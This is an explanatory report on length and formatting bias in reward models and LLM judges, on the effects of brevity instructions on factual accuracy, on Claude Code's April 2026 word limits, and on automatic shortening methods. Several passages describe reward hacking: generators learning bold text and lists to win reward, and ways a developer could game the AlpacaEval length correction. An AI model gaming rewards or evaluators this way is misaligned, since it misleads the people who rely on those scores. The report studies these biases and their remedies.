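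Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, plotted reward against length for a reward model trained on conversational data. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. They also tested a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. It picked the answer people had chosen 66 per cent of the time overall, but 81 per cent of the time when that answer was the longer one and 48 per cent, no better than chance, when it was the shorter one.

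### LLM judges and the length-controlled win rate

Developers often replace human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model used to grade or compare texts, and these judges also tend to favour longer answers. One widely used test, AlpacaEval, gives a chatbot 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

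Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could raise a model's AlpacaEval score. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, scored 50 per cent against its own answers. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64 per cent. When they told it to be concise but still give all the necessary information, the rate fell to 23 per cent.

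Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. It fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + φ × tanh(D / s) + d

Here, a is the general difference in quality between the chatbot and the baseline, and d adjusts for how difficult the instruction is. D is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length, separately for each chatbot. Setting D to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*.

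Suppose, using invented values, that a is −0.4, φ is 1, d is 0 and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Then z is 0.36 and the chatbot wins 59 per cent of the time. Without the length term, z is −0.4 and the win rate is 40 per cent, so the chatbot wins more than half the time only because its answer is longer.

A developer could game the correction by cutting short the answers that a chatbot gets wrong. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the chatbot first.

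After the correction for length, GPT-4's win rate varied only between 42 and 52 per cent when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. One older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking, while open models trained with RLHF tended to fall. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase was measured on 38 models and could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters are also an imperfect standard, and the Arena has its own correction for length and formatting, called style control.

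Length still affects the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length moved one model's score between 23 and 29 per cent.

### Bold text and lists

Reward models and judges also respond to formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and asked which version was better. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of cases, with emojis in 87 per cent and with a list in 76 per cent. Human voters in a set of Arena comparisons also tended to prefer bold text and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emojis. In some cases, bold text led GPT-4 to choose an answer with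 worse content.

A very small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with a public set of comparisons, removed every pair that contained the feature being tested, either lists or bold text, and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored answers with lists higher than the same answers without them 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. The figure rose to 71.5 per cent when these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, at most about 100 pairs, and to 77.5 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent. For bold text, adding pairs at the same 0.7 per cent share raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

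The bias then spread to generators. Training Llama 3 on the choices of these reward models made bold text and lists more common in its answers, even when the reward model had seen no deliberately biased data. The increase was larger when training repeatedly collected fresh answers and scored them, because the generator could keep finding what earned reward. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training once on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

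Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about the risk that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) accordingly treats length as one of four biases, along with paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

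### Removing the effect of length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token or character. The right amount is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. When Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty to all 33 of their reward models, the average size of the correlation with length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty was too weak for some models and made others favour short answers.

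*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The last layer puts out two scores, Q for quality and L for length, and their sum learns to predict the raters' choices in the usual way. Training also minimises

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This pushes the first correlation towards 0 and the second towards 1. Once the reward model is finished, the developer discards L and trains the generator on Q alone. At any given answer length, LLM judges scored generators trained this way higher than those trained with a length penalty. The method is limited because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. A score that rose with length and then fell could have zero correlation with length and still depend on it.

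Zhang and colleagues adapted the two scores to formatting. Many batches of training data contain no bold text, which makes the correlation unstable, so they grouped the pairs that had it and skipped the extra term for the others. Correcting for both features reduced the preference for bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little or no loss of accuracy on other tests. Deleting every pair with either feature also removed the bias, but discarded 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

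Huang and colleagues' method needs no retraining. It assumes that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. It estimates the bonus for each answer by averaging the rewards of many answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length, and then subtracts that average from the answer's reward. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 4.0 and a 100-word answer scores 3.5, but answers of about 300 words average 3.8 and answers of about 100 words average 2.9. After subtraction the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

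Correcting the rewards for length reduced their average correlation with length from 0.29 to about 0.02 and raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3 points on average. The worst-affected reward model lost about 1 point with the main version of the method. The team also used the corrected rewards to train Llama 3 directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). With one of the reward models, the length-controlled win rate rose from 42 to 51 per cent and the average answer shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. A simple length penalty achieved 50 per cent and 1,989 characters, which suggests that much of the benefit came from correcting for length rather than from the particular method used.

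Zhao and colleagues allow for a curved relationship between length and reward during training. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. They then train a small second network to predict the reward from the length of an answer alone. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from the raters' choices, but with a penalty if its scores correlate with the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two every eight steps, so that the small network adjusts to whatever bias remains.

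Zhao and colleagues tested three of these remedies under the same conditions, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Accuracy is agreement with human choices. The length-controlled win rate compares a generator after DPO training with the same generator before it.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Win rate | Average tokens |
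|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| Separate scores (ODIN) | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve evened out the reward model's accuracy the most, and it gave the shortest answers and the highest win rate. The separate scores came closer to it in best-of-8 selection, where they had a win rate of 71.4 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the fitted curve and 68.3 per cent without correction.

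Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the reward model's training data to reduce length bias. When a reward model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, they used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite A at B's length, aiming to keep its meaning. If the shortened A scored below B, the original preference probably came from length. Using several rewrites per pair, they classified 47 per cent of about 50,000 pairs as biased. They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

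This nearly doubled the length-controlled win rate of the resulting generator, from 19 to 37 per cent, and shortened its answers to little more than half their previous length. The reward model improved less. In pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Its average score on RewardBench was about 50 per cent both before and after. On a newer version of that benchmark, its score for recognising factual answers rose from 36 to 46 per cent, but its mathematics score fell from 35 to 24 per cent. The method seems to have stopped the reward model from favouring longer answers without making it good at assessing content.

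The new labels also depend heavily on the rewriting. If shortening A removes a useful detail, the reward model may be right to score it below B, and the new label misrepresents the original comparison. Kim and colleagues used a second model to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them.

No remedy is clearly best yet. Each team found its own method better than the alternatives it tested, and the alternatives perform differently from one paper to another. Separating the scores slightly improved the length-controlled win rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But when Kim and colleagues rebuilt the method on a smaller model, it scored 12 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for an uncorrected reward model.

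### When length is part of quality

All of these remedies risk removing something that readers want. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the content of 500 answers from ten models, all now old. The core answer made up about 42 per cent of the text, helpful additional information 21 per cent, explanation about 12 per cent, irrelevant material 18 per cent and pleasantries 5 per cent. A correction based only on length treats a useful explanation the same as an irrelevant aside of equal length.

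Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old usually calls for detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy probably calls for a direct answer. On WebGPT comparisons, their uncorrected reward model matched human preferences 62.2 per cent of the time. Balancing the data by length reduced this to 59.1 per cent, and separating the scores as in *ODIN* reduced it to 57.9 per cent. Separating the scores cut the error rate from 64 to 39 per cent on pairs labelled as not needing length, but raised it from 19 to 45 per cent on pairs where length mattered.

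Their own method keeps both scores and adds a third output, computed from the user's prompt alone, that sets the weight of the length score. This raised accuracy to 63.2 per cent and brought the overall correlation between reward and length close to zero. They then used the reward models to train generators and had GPT-4o compare each one's answers with those of a generator trained on the uncorrected reward. The generator trained with prompt-dependent weights won 37 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent, with the rest tied. The one trained on balanced data gave very brief answers, averaging 125 tokens instead of 261, and it won 25 per cent and lost 45 per cent. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, so this comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by brevity.

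A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because accuracy is measured as agreement with the people who chose the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, people had chosen the longer answer in 58 per cent of pairs, so a program that always picked the longer answer would be 58 per cent accurate. If some of those people chose an answer because it looked thorough, a reward model that stops making the same mistake will lose accuracy while getting better at identifying good answers. But if they chose it because it included a necessary warning, the same loss means the model has become worse at identifying complete answers. Telling these cases apart requires checking the facts in the answers, including whether the extra sentences are true, since length can affect factual precision as well as completeness.

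Zhao and colleagues accept that people's preferences may depend partly on length. Huang and colleagues' method allows for this with a constant that sets how much of the estimated length effect to subtract. A developer can use it to keep part of the preference for longer answers, but still has to decide how much of that preference is justified.

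## Instructions to be brief: factual answers and Claude Code

A developer whose chatbot writes too much, perhaps because its reward model favoured long answers, can shorten the answers without further training by telling the chatbot in the system prompt to be brief. Many applications do this to save money and reply faster, as Dora (2025) points out in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*. The effect on accuracy depends on the question. A short biography tends to contain a smaller share of errors than a long one, but many models have been more likely to go along with a question's false assumption when told to be brief.

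### Questions that assume something false

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Phare*, a set of tests developed by Giskard, a company that checks AI systems for faults. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) collected misleading forum posts and articles from satirical websites such as The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts. They used a language model to turn this material into questions, which they then reviewed by hand. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. The story is invented, but a model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan.

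Seventeen models answered such questions under neutral instructions, for example "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and under instructions to be concise. The latter asked for a brief or short answer, or one "in a few words", without setting an exact limit. Each model gave about 430 answers under neutral instructions and 446 under concise ones. Three LLM judges marked every answer, and the majority decided. An answer passed if it did not present the satirical story as fact. When the question assumed an invented event, a model could pass by saying that the event never happened or that it knew of no such event.

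Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when instructed to be concise. Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass rate fell the most, from 84 per cent with neutral instructions to 64 per cent with concise ones. GPT-4o's fell from 74 to 63 per cent. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change, but with this number of answers the test would often miss a real difference of less than about 6 points.

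LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, which could have produced the same result. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore checked the judges' marks by hand on 50 answers given under each kind of instruction, and found three mistakes in each group. This suggests that a bias towards length doesn't explain the largest falls. But with samples this small, the judges' error rates could still differ between groups by up to about 9 percentage points, so the bias might explain some of the smaller falls.

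Dora argues that a model told to be brief may invent a short answer because a good rebuttal needs room to point out the false assumption, explain the mistake and give the correct information. But space can't fully explain the result, because the judges accepted very short rebuttals, such as "No country has such a plan." Another possible explanation is that, in training text, a request for a few words usually precedes a name or a date, and seldom a correction. This is conjecture, and testing it would require instructions that ask for brevity but also invite the model to question the premise.

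The 17 models are now old, and Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes later tests that included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were little or no better at resisting hallucination than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but not at noticing a false premise in a leading question. Berenstein does not compare neutral and concise instructions, so it remains unclear whether instructions to be brief still have this effect on newer models.

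### Why longer answers contain more errors

Brevity looks better in tests that ask for facts about real people and things. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. A program then split each answer into single claims and looked for support in Wikipedia and, if it found none there, in Google results. Its verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers on 89 per cent of 786 claims.

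Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at about 500. In the other descriptions it fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

The longer biographies still contained many more true facts. If a biography made ten claims per 100 words (an invented figure), the 100-word version would contain about 9.5 true claims and 0.5 false ones, while the 500-word version would contain about 45 true and 5 false. Precision falls with length, but completeness rises if readers need some of the additional facts.

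The decline in precision may also be slightly exaggerated, because the program counted claims as errors when it found no support for them. Long answers probably include more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when they are true. In other tests, *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that errors in long answers were more often claims unsupported by the evidence than claims contradicted by it.

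Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They made the opening sentence of a biography false, for example by moving the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2 per cent after a false opening and 90.8 per cent after the original. In unaltered biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no significant link between claims further apart.

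They also tested whether a model becomes less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account. GPT-4o wrote a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed between about 92.3 and 92.8 per cent regardless of the first section's length.

They settled on the explanation that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and fills the remaining space with guesses. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics, combining the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was between 2 and 3 percentage points higher when the model split the 400 words between two topics. For early life and career, for instance, it was 88.3 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent when each topic filled 400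 words.

This is fairly good evidence that exhausted knowledge matters, although it comes from a single model, and Zhao and colleagues could only infer the model's knowledge from its output. One of their examples suggests a different problem. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In a 200-word version, it wrongly dated his appointment to 2009. The model apparently had the right date available but failed to use it in the longer text.

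*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) examines failures of this kind in 16 small open models, using 3,000 factual questions on 600 Wikipedia topics. Each model answered the five questions on a topic both separately and in a single request. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. Running out of facts cannot explain this gap, because both versions asked for the same five facts.

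When the models answered five questions together, accuracy fell from 51 per cent on the first to 30 per cent on the fifth. Part of this decline could come from the order of the questions, since the language model that drafted them from Wikipedia articles may have started with the best-known facts.

Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. After four correct answers, the next was correct 57 per cent of the time, but after three wrong answers, it was correct only 24 per cent of the time. ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors building on one another. However, half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and this mixture alone could produce similar runs. If a model answered 60 per cent of questions correctly on familiar topics and 20 per cent on obscure ones, with no answer affecting another, four correct answers would almost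 certainly mean the topic was familiar, so the next would be correct about 60 per cent of the time. Three wrong answers would usually mean the topic was obscure, and the next would be correct about 24 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) provides stronger evidence that errors spread. Its experiments varied how much of a model's earlier text was correct, and this strongly affected the accuracy of what the model wrote next. Introducing errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Zhao and colleagues saw no lasting effect, possibly because they altered only the opening sentence, and few later facts depend on a detail such as a date of birth. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the decline comes from exhausted knowledge and how much from earlier errors.

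Length can also be a sign of error. In tests of two small models on factual questions, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length identified wrong answers about as well as much more complex detectors. If a model writes differently when unsure, a word limit may hide this sign without making the model more accurate. This would be an example of causal Goodhart.

### What brevity improves and what it harms

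The findings on biographies and false premises are compatible because the model has different choices in each case. In a biography it can choose which facts to include, so with less space it can keep to the ones it is most likely to get right. A question with a false premise asks for one particular fact, which doesn't exist. The answer "Italy" to the question about elite units is about as brief as possible, and its factual precision is zero. Moving from 500 words to 100 can therefore improve a biography, while an instruction to answer in a few words makes a model more likely to accept an invented story.

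In the experiment with five questions, ul Islam and colleagues varied the number of questions and not the space for answering them, so a user may get more accurate answers by asking for one thing at a time, rather than by setting a word limit. A word limit on a five-part question leaves less space for each part.

Neither the precision score nor Phare's test counts missing facts. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) provides some evidence on completeness. The researchers collected requests that tend to produce extremely long answers, such as one for 1,200 trivia questions about space exploration, and tested the effect of adding a fixed reminder to be concise. The reminder made extremely long answers less common in most of the nine models tested, which included GPT-5. It also changed some answers from fully correct to partly correct, because the models trimmed supporting detail.

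However, longer answers are not always more complete. *Beyond Precision* compared several models and found a clear trade-off between precision and completeness only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose answers were excessively long. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini ranked last on precision but first on both completeness and a measure that combines the two.

On reasoning problems, where usually only the final answer counts, brevity can improve accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) selected 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which large models had done worse than small ones. Limiting responses to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points, from 40 to about 67 per cent. The small models' accuracy fell by 3 points. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating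 too much.

The size of this gain is misleading, because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done poorly. Where a model has mostly failed, almost any change of prompt is likely to turn some wrong answers into right ones. A fair estimate of the overall effect would need all 1,485 problems, including those that the large models solved with long answers but might get wrong in 50 words. Even on the 115 chosen problems, brevity did not help the large models catch up on reading comprehension, where Hakim thinks they needed the space to combine information from several sentences. Accuracy also fell when Hakim told the models to give only the final answer, with no working.

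A developer who wants higher precision could ask for it directly instead of using length as a proxy. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told it to give only information that met a stated level of confidence, such as 90 per cent. With the 90 per cent instruction, 3.8 per cent of its biographies reached 90 per cent precision, compared with 5.5 per cent without it.

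Training worked better. Gong and colleagues took biographies the model had written, removed the claims it was least confident in until the rest met a chosen level of precision, and trained the model on the results. The share of biographies that met the 90 per cent target rose to 12.6 per cent. When asked for complete accuracy, the trained model achieved it 23.6 per cent of the time, while the untrained one never did. This method also removes text, but it selects what to remove by the model's confidence in each claim. Most biographies still missed their targets, so a user could not rely on the stated level of precision.

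### Claude Code's word limits

Limiting a model's comments to the user can also affect its other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads files, edits code and runs tests by making *tool calls*, which are requests that the model sends to other programs. It writes comments to the user between these calls and a report of its work at the end. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a limit on this text in April 2026 made the assistant worse at programming.

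Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The company says this verbosity makes the model better at hard problems, but it also means the model produces more tokens. To reduce the verbosity, Anthropic used training, changed the product's display and added a line to the system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". As worded, the exception applied only to final responses.

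Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. It released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

By then Anthropic was investigating complaints that Claude had become worse. As part of this work it ran *ablations*, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a wider set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits in its release of 20 April, four days after introducing them. Anthropic says the limits harmed performance in combination with other changes to the prompt.

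A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose a model normally solves 70 per cent of the tasks in an evaluation, and a new prompt reduces this to 67 per cent. Testing each prompt on a separate random set of tasks would require about 1,900 tasks per prompt before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Running both prompts on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, but with only a few hundred tasks the drop could still easily go unnoticed. The original evaluations may have been too small, or may have lacked the kind of task on which performance fell. Anthropic does not say which, or name the evaluation that revealed the problem.

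Anthropic does not explain how the limits harmed the model's work, so any mechanism is conjecture. The comments between tool calls may also serve as notes. A language model draws on its earlier text as it writes, so a sentence about why it rejected one fix might stop it from trying the same fix later. Under a 25-word limit, the model could omit that sentence. The model may also have taken the demand for brevity as a sign that the user wanted a quick job, and checked its work less thoroughly.

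The 100-word limit on final reports could have caused a different kind of harm, by leaving out information the user needed. For example, a report might omit a warning that the new code fails on empty files. The code would be no worse and could still pass its tests, so an evaluation that only runs the code would not detect the omission. Anthropic gives no figures on how complete the reports were.

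### Two other faults

The word limits were in use for only four days, so they cannot explain most of the complaints, which Anthropic had been investigating since early March. Anthropic described two earlier changes that also made Claude Code worse.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption |
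| Word limits | 16 April | 20 April | Less text |

Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, the lower setting did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Users said they would rather have the better results by default and choose the faster setting for simple tasks. The change was a poor trade-off between speed and quality, but it did not limit the length of answers.

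The change to idle sessions went wrong because of a programming error. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it did so at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. This makes it more plausible that Claude's comments served as notes, but the evidence is indirect, because the fault deleted reasoning, whereas the word limits shortened comments.

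The error may have affected heavy users in particular. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such resumed sessions than in new ones. All three faults were in the software and instructions around the models, and Willison stressed that the models themselves were not the cause.

Anthropic says users' reports and reproducible examples helped it find the problems. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also test it for longer before release and introduce it gradually. More of its staff will use the exact public version. These checks should catch more declines in programming ability, but they will catch missing information in final reports only if some of the evaluations measure it.

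### A shorter system prompt for newer models

Three months later, Anthropic removed far more instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) says the company had deleted over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic had found that its instructions constrained the models too much and sometimes conflicted. A single request could include instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to use some of its reasoning to resolve the conflict.

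One of the old rules was a length limit. By default, the model was to write no comments in its code, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew that this was wrong for some complex code, but kept the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. Under the new prompt, the model is to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. This is closer to what a programmer wants than a fixed limit, although it relies on the newer models' better judgement.

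Some of the deleted lines may have been useful despite the July result. Anthropic reports only the effect of removing the text as a whole, so the benefit of removing harmful lines may have offset the loss of useful ones. The finding of no measurable loss also depends on what the evaluations cover. Anthropic's tests had found no regression before it released the word limits in April, either.

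## Shortening and summarising: what is cut and what the scores miss

Telling a model to be brief can raise or lower its accuracy, but it leaves no full version to compare with the short one. When a program shortens a finished text, a reader can check exactly what was cut against the original. In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) read 936 deletions against the original texts. More than half harmed the answer, although the automatic measures had shown no problem.

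They also found that the two kinds of shortening work differently. Adding "Be concise" to the prompt shortened the answers of three open models by 36 to 50 per cent. The models wrote a different, smaller answer rather than leaving out sentences that repeated others.

### The truncation baseline

The simplest way to shorten an answer is to keep its first few hundred tokens and discard the rest. Alyosify and colleagues use this *truncation baseline* as the standard that any other method has to beat. If a method reduces a 500-token answer to 350 tokens, they compare the result with the first 350 tokens of the original. The method has reduced verbosity, and not just length, only if its version keeps more of the original's content than the truncated one.

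Their own first method failed this test after passing a more usual one. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, including a stop marker that ends the answer. The method raised the stop marker's score as the answer grew longer, but only when the next token was uncertain. Because it changed no other scores, the output was always the opening of the original answer. With the chosen settings, an answer ended at the first point of fairly high uncertainty after about 380 to 400 tokens, whatever it was about.

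In the final test, this saved 20 to 34 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model. The team had set limits beforehand on how much the answers could lose on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, and the method stayed within them for all three models. The limits were generous, at 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The answers that the method changed lost 0.10 to 0.18 in recall on average.

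An audit of one model's answers found that the method removed none of the 12 redundant sentences in the answers it shortened. All 56 sentences it did remove contained something new. Seven of the eight cuts came in the middle of a sentence.

The team tried 23 more families of methods that need no training, including choosing among several drafts and deleting single clauses. None selected content better than truncation. A model asked to identify its own redundant sentences did no better than chance. Even perfect knowledge of which sentences to drop would have raised BERTScore recall by only about 0.02 over truncation. That gap may be small partly because BERTScore responds little to the loss of important content.

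### What ROUGE, BERTScore and conciseness scores measure

ROUGE and BERTScore both compare a text with a reference, often a human-written summary. ROUGE counts shared words. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1, recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, so it doesn't measure whether the summary is true.

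Suppose the reference is "The drug reduced pain in some adults with arthritis of the knee."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain in adults with arthritis of the knee. | 92% | 100% |
| Some adults with knee arthritis had less pain on the drug. | 67% | 73% |

The first summary omits "some", so it suggests that the drug works for such adults in general. It still scores higher than the second, which keeps the qualifier but uses different words. With ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, the gap in recall widens to 82 per cent against 27.

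BERTScore handles paraphrase better. It uses a language model to turn each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in context. It then matches each word of the reference with the most similar word in the summary, and recall is the average of these similarities. "Less pain" can therefore score as a match for "reduced pain". But a missing "some" is still only one word in 12. If the other 11 words match at 0.98 and the best match for "some" is 0.6 (invented figures), recall is still about 0.95. An optional setting that gives rare words more weight makes the problem worse, because "some", "may" and "not" are all common.

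Both scores favour truncation, because every remaining word matches the original exactly. They are also weak evidence that a summary is true. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) uses agreement with a reference text, in words and in meaning, as a proxy for the absence of hallucinations. A summary that copies a sentence but changes one decisive word can score very well on that measure.

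Neither score shows whether a text is too long. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that does, without needing a reference text. A language model shortens an answer in three ways: it summarises the answer in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that seems unnecessary. The less the answer shrinks, the more concise it is rated.

In a test on answers about 50 Wikipedia pages, this measure agreed with people 90 to 94 per cent of the time about which of two answers was more concise. But the test was easy, because GPT-4o had made the wordy answers by padding the originals with repetition. Always picking the shorter answer would probably have done about as well.

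The measure would also be a risky training goal. An answer that omits a necessary warning has no warning to delete, so it can count as perfectly concise. Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that regulatory disclosures in finance may look redundant even though the answer needs them.

### Hiding sentences that repeat earlier ones

Alyosify and colleagues' second method, ELIDE, deletes individual sentences instead of the end of an answer. Each time the model finishes a sentence, ELIDE compares that sentence's embedding with those of the sentences already shown to the reader. If one of them is similar enough, a second model estimates the probability that the two most similar sentences imply the new one, a task called *natural-language inference*. If the probability is at least 50 per cent, ELIDE hides the new sentence. Safeguards protect code, tables, headings and any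 sentence with a number or name that has not yet appeared.

The hidden sentence stays in the model's context, so the rest of the answer is unchanged. ELIDE therefore saves reading time but not the computation needed to generate the text.

On 24 new prompts, ELIDE removed between 0.9 and 2.2 per cent of the text, depending on the model. The team read all 40 deletions. Of these, 29 removed something the reader had already seen, such as "Use a comfortable mattress and pillow" after "Use comfortable bedding and pillows", and only four removed a specific detail.

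The team then ran ELIDE on the same three models' answers to 670 public prompts, 2,010 answers in all. For each sentence of the original answer, the main automatic measure used another inference model to look for a sentence in the shortened version that implied it. Other checks covered numbers, names, lists and tables. ELIDE did well on all of them and kept more content than truncation for every model.

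The reading gave the opposite result. The team read 936 of the 1,023 deletions in context, using categories it had fixed in advance, and judged 59 per cent harmful because they lost content or damaged the form of the answer. The harm was of four kinds:

- ELIDE deleted properties that several items in a list share. In a list of names, "It is a unisex name" could remain under one name and disappear from the next, so a reader could no longer tell whether the second name was unisex.
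- It deleted the answer itself because it resembled the question. "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" disappeared in this way. Of the deletions of this kind, 84 per cent were harmful.
- It deleted repetition that the user wanted, such as a song's chorus or the speakers' names in a dialogue.
- It mistook the full stop in expressions such as "e.g." and ".357" for the end of a sentence and left fragments behind.

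The automatic measure missed the first kind because it used the same test as ELIDE, which checks whether some remaining sentence implies the deleted one. "It is a unisex name" counts as implied because an identical sentence about a different name remains. The two inference models shared no parameters, but using a separate model could not correct a flaw in the test. The team also asked a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, whether a reader could recover what was missing. Its output was yes for about nine in ten of the harmful deletions.

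### A narrower scope instead of a stricter threshold

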